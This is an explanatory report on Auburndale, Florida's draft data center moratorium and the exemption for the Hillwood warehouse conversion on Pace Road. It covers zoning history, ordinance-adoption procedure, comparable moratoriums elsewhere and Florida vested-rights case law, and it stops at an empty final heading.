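# Auburndale, Florida's 2026 data center moratorium and its exemption for the Hillwood project on Pace Road

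## Auburndale, the Pace Road project and how zoning works

Auburndale is a small city in Polk County, Florida, between Lakeland and Winter Haven. In November 2026 its staff drafted a moratorium on data centers, a temporary local law that would stop the city from accepting or approving applications for them while it writes better standards. The moratorium would probably last a year. It would not apply to the one project that residents were fighting, a plan by the Texas developer Hillwood Development Company to turn two warehouses on Pace Road into a data center. Commander (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* that the project would be exempt because the site's existing zoning allows the use.

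That reason could mean that Florida law had given the owner a right that no new ordinance could take away, in which case the staff had little choice. It could also mean that the city was free to include the project but preferred not to risk a lawsuit. The answer depends largely on what the city had already granted for the site, and when.

### The site and the parties

Auburndale had about 15,600 residents in the 2020 census. An elected City Commission passes ordinances and votes on zoning, and a city manager runs the staff who review developers' submissions. The disputed site is near Florida Polytechnic University and Interstate 4, the highway between Tampa and Orlando. The project, publicly called the Auburndale Technology Center, includes 75 acres of industrial land and the two existing warehouses on it.

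In early November 2026, the city posted a history of the land on Facebook, which Commander summarizes. Auburndale annexed the property in 2023, which brought it under the city's rules. That December, the city approved it for industrial development, with permitted uses that "ultimately" allow a data center. Construction of the first two buildings began in early 2024. Pace Road DC Development, LLC bought the property in December 2025 and submitted plans to convert the interiors in November 2026.

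The phrase "first two buildings" suggests there may be more. The center would start at about 350 megawatts and might reach 700 at full build, but it is not clear whether the added capacity would go into the same warehouses or new ones. An exemption for the two existing buildings would be narrower than one for everything that could be built on the 75 acres.

The company bought land that the city had already zoned, about six months before commissioners in neighboring Lakeland asked their attorney to draft a data center moratorium. LkldNow's *Lakeland takes first step toward data center moratorium* (2026) dates that request to June 12, 2026. A buyer who pays for land because of its zoning has a stronger complaint if the rules then change, though how much stronger depends on Florida law.

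The owner is named Pace Road DC Development. Developers often hold each property in a separate company, and this may be one of Hillwood's, but the city's account, as Commander relays it, does not explain how the two are related. According to Baxtel's industry directory entry *Hillwood*, Ross Perot Jr. founded the Dallas firm in 1988, and its flagship is AllianceTexas, a very large mixed development in Texas. Meta's campus there has 2.5 million square feet of buildings on 150 acres, according to AllianceTexas' promotional page *Data Center*. Hillwood has also faced local opposition. In March 2026 the council of Joliet, Illinois, approved the firm's $20 billion data center on 795 acres despite a backlash, while promising oversight, according to a headline collected in The Real Deal's *powerhouse data centers*.

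Brokers were offering land on Pace Road to data center companies well before the dispute. A listing last updated in May 2025, CommercialCafe's *Central Florida Data Center Campus*, advertises a 140-acre campus on the road with up to 350 megawatts, meant for "hyperscalers and major operators". An undated directory entry, datacenterHawk's *Lincoln Property Group · MCO01*, places a planned 60-megawatt facility at 810 Pace Road. It is unclear whether either is the Hillwood site. The first listing's 350 megawatts match the opening phase of the Auburndale Technology Center, but its acreage does not, so it may describe a larger tract that includes the warehouses or a different one nearby. If the tract includes the warehouses, the site was being marketed for a data center about seven months before the sale and a year and a half before residents packed a meeting about it.

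Commander gives no floor area for the warehouses and names no tenant. Developers commonly seek approval before anyone has named the operator. In Fort Meade, another city in Polk County, FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Fort Meade moves forward with controversial $2.6B data center project* listed the operator as still unknown even after the city had backed the project. This matters to neighbors because the operator's choice of equipment strongly affects how much noise a site makes and how much water it uses.

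### How a warehouse becomes a data center

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The servers sit in long rows of racks. The utility delivers electricity at high voltage, transformers lower the voltage, and batteries and backup generators supply power during an outage. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system must continuously remove from the building.

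A warehouse already has the floor, roof and road access, but it lacks the power and cooling, which are the costly part. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024), a state filing, describes a 126,150-square-foot interior fit-out of a building in Pflugerville. The work included electrical busway (enclosed metal bars that distribute current along the rows), cable trays and "hot aisle containment", which walls off the aisles where servers blow out hot air so that it does not mix with the cold. The estimated cost was $86.4 million, or about $685 a square foot, and the schedule ran from October 2024 to June 2025.

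That is less than eight months, so a conversion that fast could start and finish within a one-year moratorium. Pace Road would be a far bigger job, and a power connection of that size may take longer than the construction. Still, the comparison explains why residents would see little use in a pause that lets this project go ahead.

Converting warehouses into data centers is not unusual. Prologis (2024), which owns warehouses around the world, calls these conversions one of the keys to its data center strategy. In December 2024 it announced the sale of one near Chicago with a marketed capacity of 32 megawatts. The first phase in Auburndale would have roughly eleven times that capacity, which is why local reporters call it a hyperscale data center, the term for a very large one that usually serves a single big cloud or AI company. Each law or ordinance sets its own threshold. Such a center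 can consume as much energy as hundreds of thousands of homes, according to a Birmingham, Alabama, official cited in Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules*.

From the road, the converted warehouses might not look very different. The objections concern what goes inside them and what has to be placed next to them.

### The dispute in November 2026

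The owner's plans reached the city in November, and the city's Facebook post answering what it called numerous inquiries followed within days. On Tuesday, November 10, hundreds of people packed a public workshop. Kveglis (2026) reported for the television station Fox 13, in *Proposed Auburndale data center draws scrutiny over power demand, water use*, that residents and local leaders at the workshop challenged the developers over the project's demand for power and water.

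A day later, the same station reported that more than 1,000 residents had "mobilized" against the project (Bayron, 2026, *Could tech giants eye Florida for data centers after midterms?*). "Mobilized" could include people who signed a petition or joined an online group, so the figure is compatible with the hundreds at the workshop but is not a reliable head count. Bayron also reported a wider fear that restrictions on data centers elsewhere in the country would push large projects toward Florida.

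At the City Commission meeting on Monday, November 16, residents spoke about noise, water use, electricity and the distance to schools and homes. James Fishback, who had run unsuccessfully for the Republican nomination for governor, also spoke. He wanted Byron Donalds, the governor-elect, to tell the commission that he opposed the center and, after his inauguration, to use the governor's full regulatory power against it. Commander, drawing on the local station Tampa Bay 28, reported that the city was still considering the moratorium. The article quotes no commissioner, so it does not show where the people who would vote on the moratorium stood.

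The Auburndale Technology Center promises permanent jobs, hundreds of millions of dollars in economic impact and $1 billion in new tax revenue for Auburndale over 15 years. It estimates that it will use 4,665 gallons of water a day. The tax figure deserves some caution because it is the project's own estimate and is very large for a city of this size, at about $67 million a year, or more than $4,000 for every resident the census counted. Commander asked the center for comment on November 17 and published no reply.

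After winning the November election, Governor-elect Donalds wrote on X, "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Commander that the turnout was a good sign that most Auburndale residents did not want the project. That is a reasonable guess, though people who attend a meeting are seldom representative of the whole city. Craig Agranoff of Florida Atlantic University called the proposal an early test for Donalds, who would have to balance supporters in technology and real estate against local doubts.

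Jewett also made a point that helps explain the exemption. The city had approved the land use changes and the rezoning about three years earlier, the project had been moving forward since, and the owners might sue if local or state officials tried to stop it now. On this view, the community had its chance to say no in December 2023, before the present owner bought the land and before the crowds came. That vote matters so much because of the order in which a city grants permissions.

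### The order of local permission

Zoning divides a city's land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. In Florida, zoning must agree with the city's comprehensive plan, which sets out more broadly what kind of growth belongs where. The zoning rules are part of the city's land development regulations, which are binding and also cover site design and other aspects of development.

If a district's list of permitted uses includes what an owner plans to do, the owner may do it by right, without a vote on whether it is a good idea. If the list does not include it, the owner must ask for a rezoning, which is a public and political decision. The city gives notice and holds hearings, and the elected commission votes. Many codes also contain conditional uses, which a city allows only after examining the particular project and, often, attaching terms to it. The difference between a permitted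 and a conditional use can be reason enough for a moratorium. In Ohio, WYSU (2025) reported on a township's pause that would give the trustees time to rethink their zoning. One proposal was to change data centers from a permitted use to a conditional one to gain more oversight of each project.

A site in Citrus County, north of Tampa, is at the start of this sequence. The Deltona Corporation wants to rezone nearly 800 acres there to expand an industrial park, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*. The new zoning could eventually allow data centers, though no one has announced one for the site. County commissioners voted unanimously to have staff draft a moratorium. They can still refuse the rezoning, and the owner would lose nothing it already holds if they did.

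Fort Meade's commissioners had already granted the developer Stonebridge a zoning change and a tax break in 2025, before the protests came. In March 2026, as residents demonstrated outside the community center, the commission put off a further vote on the project and sent the matter to the planning department for a hearing (Meszaros, 2026, *Fort Meade delays voting on a massive AI data center*). Much as in Auburndale, an early zoning decision drew little notice, and a large public reaction followed a year or more later. But Fort Meade's residents could still try to influence a vote, whereas the use on Pace Road needs no further vote.

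The site plan comes after zoning. It is a detailed drawing of a development that the city checks against its existing rules. It shows features such as buildings, driveways, drainage and the planted strips that screen the site from its neighbors. Staff from different departments each review the plan for their own subject and send back comments. In a recent example from Lakeland, an engineering firm applied on May 5, 2026, for concept plan review, the first formal review, of a proposed 600,000-square-foot data center code-named Project Swan. The city's development director, Brian Rewis, stressed that the city had neither initiated nor endorsed the project, according to WUSF's *Hyperscale data center proposed for Lakeland* (2026). Four weeks later, the city sent back 13 pages of comments from 15 departments and specialties. The developer's lawyers canceled the review meeting the same day, according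 to WUSF's *Facing intense opposition, data center developer in Lakeland cancels review meeting* (2026), but the application stayed active.

Site plan review can be slow and expensive for a developer, but it differs from a rezoning because staff check whether the plan meets existing rules. A plan that does is normally entitled to approval, even if many people dislike it. Building permits work the same way, with officials checking the construction drawings against the Florida Building Code.

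The city has finished much of this sequence on Pace Road. It settled the industrial zoning in December 2023, and the builder of the two warehouses would have needed a site plan and permits before work began a few weeks or months later. Those approvals were for warehouses, and converting the interiors requires separate permits, especially for electrical and mechanical work. The city may also have reason to review the site plan again, because generators and cooling equipment usually stand outdoors and a warehouse site plan would not normally show them. Other agencies' permits are required too. Jewett saw an opening for opponents in the need for more permits and regulatory approval, which "may provide an avenue to derail the data center". That opening is smaller if the rules that staff apply contain no standards written for data centers, and the city gives the lack of such standards as its reason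 for wanting a pause.

### Where a moratorium cuts in

A moratorium can stop rezonings, site plans, building permits or all of these, depending on its text, and it ends on a set date or when the new rules are ready. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that favors moratoriums, recommends at least 180 days in its guide *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* so that residents have time to take part. LkldNow reported that Lakeland's city attorney, Palmer Davis, told commissioners that 12 months appeared to be the norm. By that measure, Auburndale's moratorium, which will likely last a year, is ordinary. A moratorium can also lead to a permanent ban, as in Groton, Connecticut, which stopped data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500.

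Whether a project like Hillwood's needs an exemption depends on which approval steps a moratorium pauses. A moratorium on rezonings alone would not affect the warehouses, because their owner is not seeking a rezoning. The project would need an exemption only if the moratorium also held up site plans or building permits. North Port, a city south of Sarasota, took a stricter approach to a project already under review. Sarasota Magazine's *Data Debate* reports that city staff may keep reviewing the application during an 18-month pause, but the city will not give it final approval.

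## What the draft moratorium covers and how a Florida city adopts one

News reports do not make clear which of these steps Auburndale would pause. Commander, who took the details from Tampa Bay 28, quoted none of the draft's clauses. The public knows the moratorium's likely length, its aim, and the exemption and the reason for it, but not how the draft defines a data center, which applications staff would hold, or what terms, if any, would allow an extension. No outlet appears to have reported a vote on the measure by early December, and the draft is not binding until the commission votes to adopt it.

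### The parts of a moratorium

Drafts from other governments suggest what the missing clauses may contain. WWALS (2026), a river conservation group, posted one from the July 8, 2026 agenda of a Florida county, apparently Madison, in the north of the state. The draft's stated purpose is to give the county time to study data centers, hold hearings and amend its comprehensive plan, land development regulations or other ordinances. If an owner sues, the county's lawyers would start with this clause to show that the pause served real planning work and was not a way of refusing one unpopular project.

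The Madison draft would stop the "acceptance, review, or approval" of applications for development permits, development orders, rezonings and site plans. Staff could not accept new applications, continue reviewing pending ones, or approve those they had finished reviewing.

Florida's planning statute, chapter 163, defines a development permit broadly enough to include a building permit. A moratorium on the Madison model would therefore stop the conversion on Pace Road unless the city wrote in an exemption. Palm Beach County's approach seems narrower. Commissioners there asked for a one-year moratorium on zoning applications, according to the county staff report *Large-Scale Data Center Moratorium* (2026). If Auburndale's staff followed that model, the warehouses would probably fall outside the moratorium anyway, and the exemption would add little.

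Which buildings a moratorium covers depends on how it defines a data center. Palm Beach County's staff took their definition from a state statute that has a category for electricity customers with very large loads. Pasco County's planning director, David Engel, wanted to settle what a large data center is before the county allowed any, as Newborn (2026) reported in *A one-year moratorium is placed on data centers in Pasco County*. Savannah, Georgia, drew up an ordinance with two thresholds. One covers data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 megawatts or more, a threshold the first phase on Pace Road would exceed 35 times over. The other bars converting warehouses and large industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers.

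Savannah's ordinance closely matches the Auburndale dispute because it expressly covers warehouse conversions. It also addresses vested rights, which are legal rights to finish a project under the old rules, and sets objective criteria for exceptions. Under such an ordinance, an owner would presumably have to show the city that a project qualified. Auburndale's staff would instead exempt the Hillwood project in advance, without requiring the owner to show that it qualified.

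A one-year moratorium may last longer or end sooner. Lake County, northwest of Orlando, extended its moratorium through June 2027 to allow more time to write rules, according to WDBO's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026). Savannah's ordinance has an automatic end date. Lakeland commissioners could vote to end a 12-month pause early if the city had workable rules by then, according to WUSF's *Lakeland commissioners to consider 12-month pause on data centers* (2026).

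The effect of Auburndale's moratorium could depend most on how the exemption is worded. Staff could name the Pace Road parcel, exempt every application that reached the city before a certain date, or exempt any site where the zoning already allows a data center. The last option would fit the reason they reportedly gave, but it could cover far more than one project. Other owners with the same permitted uses could file during the pause and claim the same exemption. The moratorium would then mainly stop projects that need a rezoning, which the commission can already refuse.

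### From draft to law

Section 166.041 of the Florida Statutes sets out how a city passes an ordinance, and chapter 163 adds steps for land development regulations. Elected officials usually start the process by asking staff for a draft. Palm Beach County's commissioners voted 6–1 to do so, according to The Real Deal's *Palm Beach County pumps breaks on data center proposals* (2026). In Lakeland, the city attorney wanted commissioners to confirm "that they want to go down this path" before drafting began. Auburndale's staff already have a draft, so the next formal step is probably the planning board.

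Under chapter 163, a city must refer a proposed land development regulation to its local planning agency, usually an appointed board, before adopting it. The board considers whether the proposal agrees with the comprehensive plan and makes a recommendation, which the elected commission may reject. If the board takes longer than two months, the commission may act without a recommendation.

The planning commission's vote can be mistaken for the final one. In Pasco County, the planning commission was due to discuss the moratorium on June 11, 2026, and the county commission on June 16, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County considers one year moratorium on data centers*. On June 12, Newborn reported that planners had passed it. If the schedule held, they had passed only a recommendation, and the county commission, which has the power to make law, had not yet voted. Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County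 commissioners vote to move forward with data center moratorium* seems to describe the same vote more cautiously, as a decision to move forward subject to changes in the language.

Under the ordinary rule in section 166.041, the city must read the ordinance, at least by title, on two separate days and publish notice at least ten days before adoption. The notice gives the date, time and place of the meeting, the title of the ordinance and where the public can inspect it.

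Under a stricter rule, the city must hold two advertised hearings if the ordinance changes the list of uses that a zoning district permits. The first hearing must be at least seven days after the first advertisement. The second must be at least ten days after the first hearing and be advertised again at least five days ahead. One of the hearings must be held after 5 p.m. on a weekday, unless the commission votes by a majority plus one for a different time.

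Whether a temporary pause changes the list of permitted uses is debatable, but a careful city attorney will follow the stricter rule. Lakeland's attorney, Palmer Davis, told WUSF that the city could not hold its first hearing before July 6 because of the notice requirements for zoning ordinances. The second hearing and final vote were planned for July 20, 38 days after the commissioners' request, but LkldNow's *Data center moratorium draws crowd and Lakeland revises hearing dates* reports that the city later changed its hearing dates. Zephyrhills, a small city in Pasco County, set its second and final reading for June 22. Tampa Bay 28's *Zephyrhills City Council votes unanimously for 1 year moratorium* reports that the council approved a one-year pause unanimously.

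For most ordinances, Florida cities must also post a business impact estimate, a short document on what the measure would cost private firms. Palm Beach County's staff attached one to their proposal, along with a letter on whether the moratorium was consistent with the county's plan. After the second reading, a majority of the commissioners present can pass the ordinance if there is a quorum. It takes effect ten days later unless the text sets another date.

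### Mistakes that can void a moratorium

Florida courts treat compliance with the notice rules as a condition of a valid ordinance, so they can strike down an entire ordinance over one violation, however good the city's reasons for passing it. In *City of Sanibel v. Buntrock* (1981), a state appeals court held a building moratorium invalid because the city had not followed the notice procedure for zoning ordinances. A moratorium could also be invalidated if the city holds the two hearings too close together, publishes a defective advertisement, or fails to consult the planning board.

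A city can pass an emergency ordinance by a two-thirds vote without the usual notice, but Section 166.041 forbids using one to change the permitted uses in a zoning district. A data center moratorium passed this way would give a developer obvious grounds for a legal challenge.

Changing the ordinance during adoption could force Auburndale to restart the process. In *Neumont v. State* (2007), a case about vacation rentals in Monroe County, the Florida Supreme Court held that a county must start again if it makes a substantial change, meaning one that alters the ordinance's general purpose. If Auburndale's commissioners responded to residents by deleting the exemption after the first reading, the pause on data centers would arguably keep the same purpose. The owner would reply that a measure advertised as exempting its project now targeted it. Commissioners who wanted to remove the exemption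 would be safer doing so before the first advertisement.

Worry about lawsuits can also keep a council from adopting a moratorium. The council of Indiantown, a village in Martin County, voted 4–1 against pausing applications because it wanted lawsuit-proof wording first (Garcia 2026, *Indiantown council votes against pausing data center projects*). Procedure can also slow an approval. In Fort Meade, one of the delays came after an attorney advised commissioners on the procedure, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Procedural hiccup delays vote on controversial Polk County data center proposal*.

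### Three applications and one ordinance

Much depends on the wording, as a hypothetical schedule illustrates. A Florida city announces a draft moratorium on Monday, February 1, 2027. The planning board reviews it on February 16, and the city publishes the first advertisement on February 19. The commission holds the first reading and hearing on March 1 and advertises again by March 10. It passes the ordinance after a second reading and hearing on March 15, and the moratorium takes effect immediately.

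Three developers apply for permits to turn warehouses into data centers. Alder files on January 20, before the announcement, and Birch files on March 8, between the readings. The pause begins on March 15, before the city has approved either application. Cedar files on March 22.

| What the ordinance provides | Alder, January 20 | Birch, March 8 | Cedar, March 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff may not accept new applications | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stopped |
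| Staff may not accept, review or approve applications | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The same freeze, with an exemption for filings before February 1 | Goes ahead | Stopped | Stopped |
| The same freeze, with an exemption for sites already zoned for data centers | Depends on the site | Depends on the site | Depends on the site |

If the city had not set an effective date, the pause would have begun on March 25, and even Cedar would have filed in time under the narrowest wording. Under the exemption based on zoning, filing dates don't matter, so Cedar could read the ordinance, then buy a suitable site and apply.

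Applicants like Birch worry city attorneys because developers can rush to file during the six weeks between announcement and adoption. Some governments try to prevent this by blocking applications before they adopt a moratorium. Palm Beach County's commissioners blocked new proposals in July 2026 while staff were still preparing the ordinance. One large project there, the 3.7-million-square-foot Central Park Commerce Center, stayed under review because its developers had filed earlier, according to Commercial Observer's *Palm Beach County Pauses Data Center Applications*. In Lakeland, a "de facto moratorium" was to begin as soon as commissioners signaled their approval, as Bayron (2026) reported in *Lakeland considers 12-month data center moratorium after 'Project Swan' backlash*. Florida courts use a doctrine called zoning in progress to decide whether such early holds are legal.

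The owner of the Pace Road site is in roughly Alder's position, because the city received its conversion plans before reports of a draft moratorium appeared. An ordinance that barred only new applications would not affect the project, even without an exemption, if those plans already amounted to a complete application. It is unclear from Commander's account whether they did.

### What staff would do with the year

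Clay County's moratorium (2026) requires staff to study data centers and recommend rules. Without such a requirement, a moratorium can expire before anyone has drafted any. Staff must study which zoning classifications and development standards suit data centers, how the buildings affect wetlands, coastal ecosystems, noise, lighting and neighboring land, and the best practices of other governments in Florida and across the country. They must then give the county commission recommendations on zoning, permits, infrastructure and environmental safeguards.

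Lakeland's experience suggests that a year is not long for this kind of study. The city planned to examine power demand, water use, traffic, noise and how other communities define large computing facilities, according to FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Lakeland City Commission holds first public hearing on proposed data center moratorium*. At a hearing, Mike Schmidt, a former member of the Polk County Planning Commission, urged the city to hire an independent engineering firm because data centers are so complex. In early December 2026, commissioners rejected a consultant's contract of nearly $275,000, as Bayron (2026) reported in *Lakeland rejects $275K consultant contract, keeps data center regulation planning in-house*. City staff will instead work with Lakeland Electric, the city's utility, to find out whether the local grid can handle such facilities. Almost six months after asking for a moratorium,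 the commissioners were still deciding who would do the technical work. Auburndale is much smaller and probably has fewer specialists to spare.

Fort Worth, Texas, instead wrote proposed rules before seeking a pause. Officials presented them to the City Council on June 2, 2026, and held an open house on June 30. On July 8 the Zoning Commission voted 7–4 to recommend denial. Its members wanted stronger regulations but could not agree on the amendments. On August 11 the council began the process for a 90-day moratorium, according to the City of Fort Worth.

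### What better standards can contain

The most basic standard governs where data centers may go. Davis called Lakeland's moratorium a "belt and suspenders approach" because, in his view, Lakeland's code already prohibits any use it does not list, including data centers. On Pace Road, by contrast, Auburndale approved a set of permitted uses that could include a data center. New rules could confine data centers to certain industrial districts or make them a conditional use, as the Ohio township proposed. The city would also have to decide whether to treat a small server building like a hyperscale campus. A Birmingham official doubted that one classification could fit all data centers, Bloomberg Government reported. A size limit like Groton's is one way to distinguish small facilities from large ones.

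Fort Worth's proposals are more detailed and turn a general complaint about noise into requirements that staff can measure on a drawing. The City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers* page lists a 250-foot setback between a data center building and any residential district or use, though parking and driveways could occupy that strip. The owner would have to keep standby generators at least 300 feet from homes and screen them fully. Rooftop cooling equipment would need an acoustic barrier one and a half times its height. Along residential land, the owner would also have to provide a 50-foot landscaped buffer, a fence and a continuous row of evergreen trees.

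Fort Worth also exempted its industrial districts from maximum sound levels, so a data center there could run loud machinery day and night without breaking a decibel limit. Auburndale's staff should check their code for a similar exemption, since the Pace Road site is industrial. A useful noise standard would set the limit at the neighbor's property line and require measurements after the equipment is running, because a developer's forecast can be wrong.

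Electricity and water are harder to handle through zoning, since utilities and state agencies control much of the supply. But a city could require each applicant to state its peak electrical demand, cooling method and daily water use, and then to report actual use every year. In Auburndale, a reporting rule would let staff check the project's estimate of its water use. A supporter of the Ohio pause wanted to go further and have data centers provide their own power generation, according to WYSU. She also pointed to a fire that reportedly occupied local firefighters for more than 30 hours, which is a reason to require an emergency plan before a center opens.

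Some of these standards, such as the 250-foot setback from property lines, would do little for the Pace Road warehouses, which are already built. Rules on generators, acoustic barriers and sound levels suit a conversion much better, because the owner has yet to install the equipment. An exemption from the pause would not necessarily exempt the project from those later rules, unless the ordinance provided for that or the owner had a vested right. But if the owner obtained its permits and installed the generators while staff were still writing the rules, the rules could come too late to affect the generators.

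## When a project is protected from new zoning rules

Staff reportedly based the exemption on the site's existing zoning, so it matters which uses that zoning permits. Minutes from 2023 list the permitted uses on Pace Road building by building, and the list does not name data centers.

### What "already zoned" means on Pace Road

Auburndale's city commission held the first reading of Ordinance 1762, which would rezone 75.89 acres north of Pace Road and east of the Polk Parkway, on November 20, 2023 (City of Auburndale, 2023). The applicant was the Lincoln Group, a developer that had the land under contract, according to LkldNow's *Clash of visions*. This is almost certainly the Hillwood site, because the acreage, the road and the planned date of the final vote, December 18, 2023, match the city's later account of that site. However, the City of Auburndale (2023) dated the annexation to December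 5, 2022, in its planning commission minutes, while Commander, relaying the city's post, dated it to 2023.

Lincoln is also the contact on the CommercialCafe listing for a 140-acre data center campus on Pace Road. That makes it more likely that someone was marketing this site for a data center by May 2025, although the listing's acreage still does not match the site's.

The ordinance established an Industrial Planned Unit Development. A planned unit development is a zoning district written for one site, where the city approves a plan for the land and a list of uses instead of applying a standard list from the code. In Auburndale, the site plan submitted with the request is binding. Under the conditions on this plan, Buildings 1 and 2, about 462,840 square feet together, could hold research and development, light manufacturing, health technology, financial institutions or "information sciences".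 Distribution could not be their primary use, and the plan prohibited outdoor storage. Buildings 3 and 4, about 494,000 square feet together, could hold distribution, e-commerce, light manufacturing and several other uses. The minutes do not list information sciences for those two buildings.

If the two existing buildings are Buildings 1 and 2, as seems likely, "warehouse" is a loose name for them. The owner could not defend a data center there as warehousing, because the plan rules out distribution as the main activity. The owner would have to argue that a data center counts as information sciences or, less naturally, as research and development. Information science usually means the study of how people collect, store and retrieve information. Servers do store and retrieve information, so the reading is plausible, but the phrase could just as well describe a laboratory or an office of programmers.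 An expansion into Buildings 3 and 4 could not rely on that phrase at all, which matters because the project might double from 350 to 700 megawatts.

The discussion in November 2023 was about trucks, loading docks and walls. Lincoln's lawyer, Tim Campbell, said the company had talked to many prospective tenants and that the choice between research space and offices would depend partly on the market. Mayor Dorothea Taylor Bogert hoped for more research and development and was uneasy about the industrial mixed use. According to the minutes, nobody mentioned a data center or its demand for electricity. Residents had a chance to oppose the rezoning, as Jewett's timeline implies, but the plans they could see at the time were for an industrial park.

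The commission may have changed the list before the final vote, so the signed ordinance and its attachments are the documents to check. It also matters whether the city ever put its reading of the site's zoning in writing. Buyers and lenders often request a zoning verification letter, in which staff confirm what a site's zoning allows. No news report mentions one for Pace Road. If staff told the buyer in a 2025 letter that the zoning allowed a data center, that letter would be very useful to the owner. If staff first reached that view in November 2026, the buyer cannot have relied on it when it bought the land.

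### A named use and an interpreted one

Other Florida governments have handled the same gap differently. A draft ordinance from the City of Palm Coast (2024) would add "data center" to the permitted uses in two areas of a planned development called Town Center, so an owner there could cite the ordinance's wording. In Lakeland, where the code does not list data centers, executive planner Audrey McGuire presumed them prohibited unless the applicant could show that they were "essentially the same as another permitted use", WUSF reported. McGuire also found that the planned unit development on part of the Project Swan site did not allow them, even though some of the land already had industrial approvals for a fertilizer plant.

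If Auburndale had followed McGuire's method, the owner would have had to argue that a data center is essentially the same as a building for information sciences. Auburndale's staff seem to have accepted that or something close to it, though the two codes may treat unlisted uses differently.

In a letter opposing Project Tango, a proposal in Palm Beach County, the environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) argued that the county had approved warehouses and a "server farm" in 2016, not an AI data center. The phrase in Auburndale's approval is much vaguer than "server farm," which clearly refers to a building full of servers, so on the wording alone Auburndale's opponents have a better argument than Earthjustice does.

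Florida courts, however, tend to resolve unclear zoning language in the owner's favor, a rule often traced to the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Rinker Materials Corp. v. City of North Miami* (1973). The reasoning is that zoning takes away freedom an owner would otherwise have, so a city should state its prohibitions clearly. With that rule and the staff's apparent support, the owner would probably win a dispute over "information sciences."

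But if a court decided that staff had misread the ordinance, their mistake would give the owner little protection. In *Town of Lauderdale-by-the-Sea v. Meretsky* (2000), a Florida appeals court let a town revoke a permit for a wall because the town had no authority to issue it. Neighbors who want to stop the project might therefore do better to challenge staff's reading of the ordinance than to fight over the moratorium.

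The binding site plan could also complicate a conversion. The minutes mention walls, landscaping and stormwater ponds, but no generator yard or substation. If the conversion needs them, the owner may have to amend the plan. Minutes from the City of Auburndale (2023) show that the owner of another Pace Road site returned to the commission in October 2023 with a change to its planned development. Many codes let staff approve small changes, so whether the commission votes would depend largely on how much equipment stands outside. A vote would give commissioners a say they normally don't have when a use is allowed by right.

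### Why favorable zoning is not enough

Even if the zoning allows a data center, Florida law gives the owner no general right to keep that zoning. A state appeals court held in *City of Gainesville v. Cone* (1979) that an owner has no vested right in existing zoning unless the facts create an estoppel against the government. Without that rule, a city could rarely tighten its standards for vacant land, since every parcel already has some zoning.

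Equitable estoppel stops a government from changing its rules against an owner who meets certain conditions. The Florida Supreme Court gave the usual test in *Hollywood Beach Hotel Co. v. City of Hollywood* (1976). The owner must have relied in good faith on some act or omission of the government, and must have changed position so much, or taken on such extensive obligations and expenses, that it would be highly inequitable and unjust to destroy the owner's right.

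Most disputes are about which government act a developer can rely on. In *Town of Largo v. Imperial Homes Corp.* (1975), an appeals court protected a developer that had bought land in reliance on a rezoning for apartments, before it had a building permit. Three years later, in *Pasco County v. Tampa Development Corp.*, the same court refused to protect a developer that had bought land under zoning already in place. A government that rezones land for a particular buyer's project invites that buyer to spend money, whereas buying land under existing zoning is an ordinary business risk.

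Lincoln looks like the Largo developer. It had the land under contract and asked for the rezoning, and if it completed the purchase afterward, it relied on the city's vote. Pace Road DC Development bought the site two years later, with zoning that the city had granted to someone else for a business park. On those facts, it looks more like the Pasco buyer, unless the city gave it some assurance before the sale. Pace Road DC Development may also argue that it inherited Lincoln's rights, since land use approvals generally pass to the next owner. But those rights would cover only what Lincoln relied on, and nothing in the 2023 minutes shows that this included a data center.

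Good faith depends partly on timing. In *Sharrow v. City of Dania* (1955), the Florida Supreme Court would not protect someone who had good reason to expect the official position to change soon. Money that the Pace Road owner spent after learning of the draft moratorium is therefore weaker evidence than money it spent in 2025. In *Sakolsky v. City of Coral Gables* (1963), however, the court protected a builder who had relied on a permit while knowing the project faced political opposition, so the crowd at the November 10 workshop did not by itself end the owner's good faith.

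Later courts have kept the test fairly strict. In *Monroe County v. Ambrose* (2003), an appeals court held that landowners in the Florida Keys could not rely on old recorded subdivision plats alone and had to show that they had changed their position. The next year, in *Coral Springs Street Systems v. City of Sunrise*, a federal appeals court read Florida law as allowing a vested right based on either equitable estoppel or clear bad faith by the city, such as stalling a proper application until new rules are ready.

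The decisions carry different weight in Polk County. Florida Supreme Court rulings bind every court in the state. The Largo and Pasco decisions came from the Second District Court of Appeal, which covered Polk County until the state moved the county into a new Sixth District on January 1, 2023. Under *Pardo v. State* (1992), a trial judge in Polk must still follow another district's decision if the Sixth District and the Supreme Court have not ruled on the point and the other districts do not conflict. The Sixth District may disagree with the older cases, so a lawsuit over Pace Road could set a new precedent. This uncertainty gives both the city and the owner a reason to settle.

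### When a new rule is already pending

A city can sometimes hold an application before the final vote on a new zoning rule. Under the pending ordinance doctrine, which Florida cities call zoning in progress, it may refuse a permit if a change that would prohibit the use was already pending when the owner applied.

Under *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), another Second District case, a zoning change can count as pending before it reaches the city's elected body if the responsible officials are making active, documented efforts that would normally lead to the change. A written instruction to staff, followed by drafts and a place on a planning board agenda, probably meets that test, but a commissioner's private wish for stricter rules does not.

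The early holds in Palm Beach County and Lakeland, which The Real Deal and Bayron reported, were based on this idea. Both governments acted in public, so they had a clear date to defend in court.

It is harder to find out when Auburndale's staff began work on the draft. The owner submitted plans before news of the draft came out, but staff may have started earlier. The pending ordinance doctrine might help the city against this owner if emails or memos show that staff were already at work in October, but not if they began drafting only after the plans arrived. A resident could request those documents, and the date stamp on the owner's plans, under Florida's public records law.

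An early start would not be enough, because the city must also act in good faith. A pause is a normal planning measure if staff began it because data centers raise problems the code does not address. If the records showed that the city invented the pause to defeat one applicant who had met every rule, the owner would have some basis for a bad faith claim.

### Protection by contract

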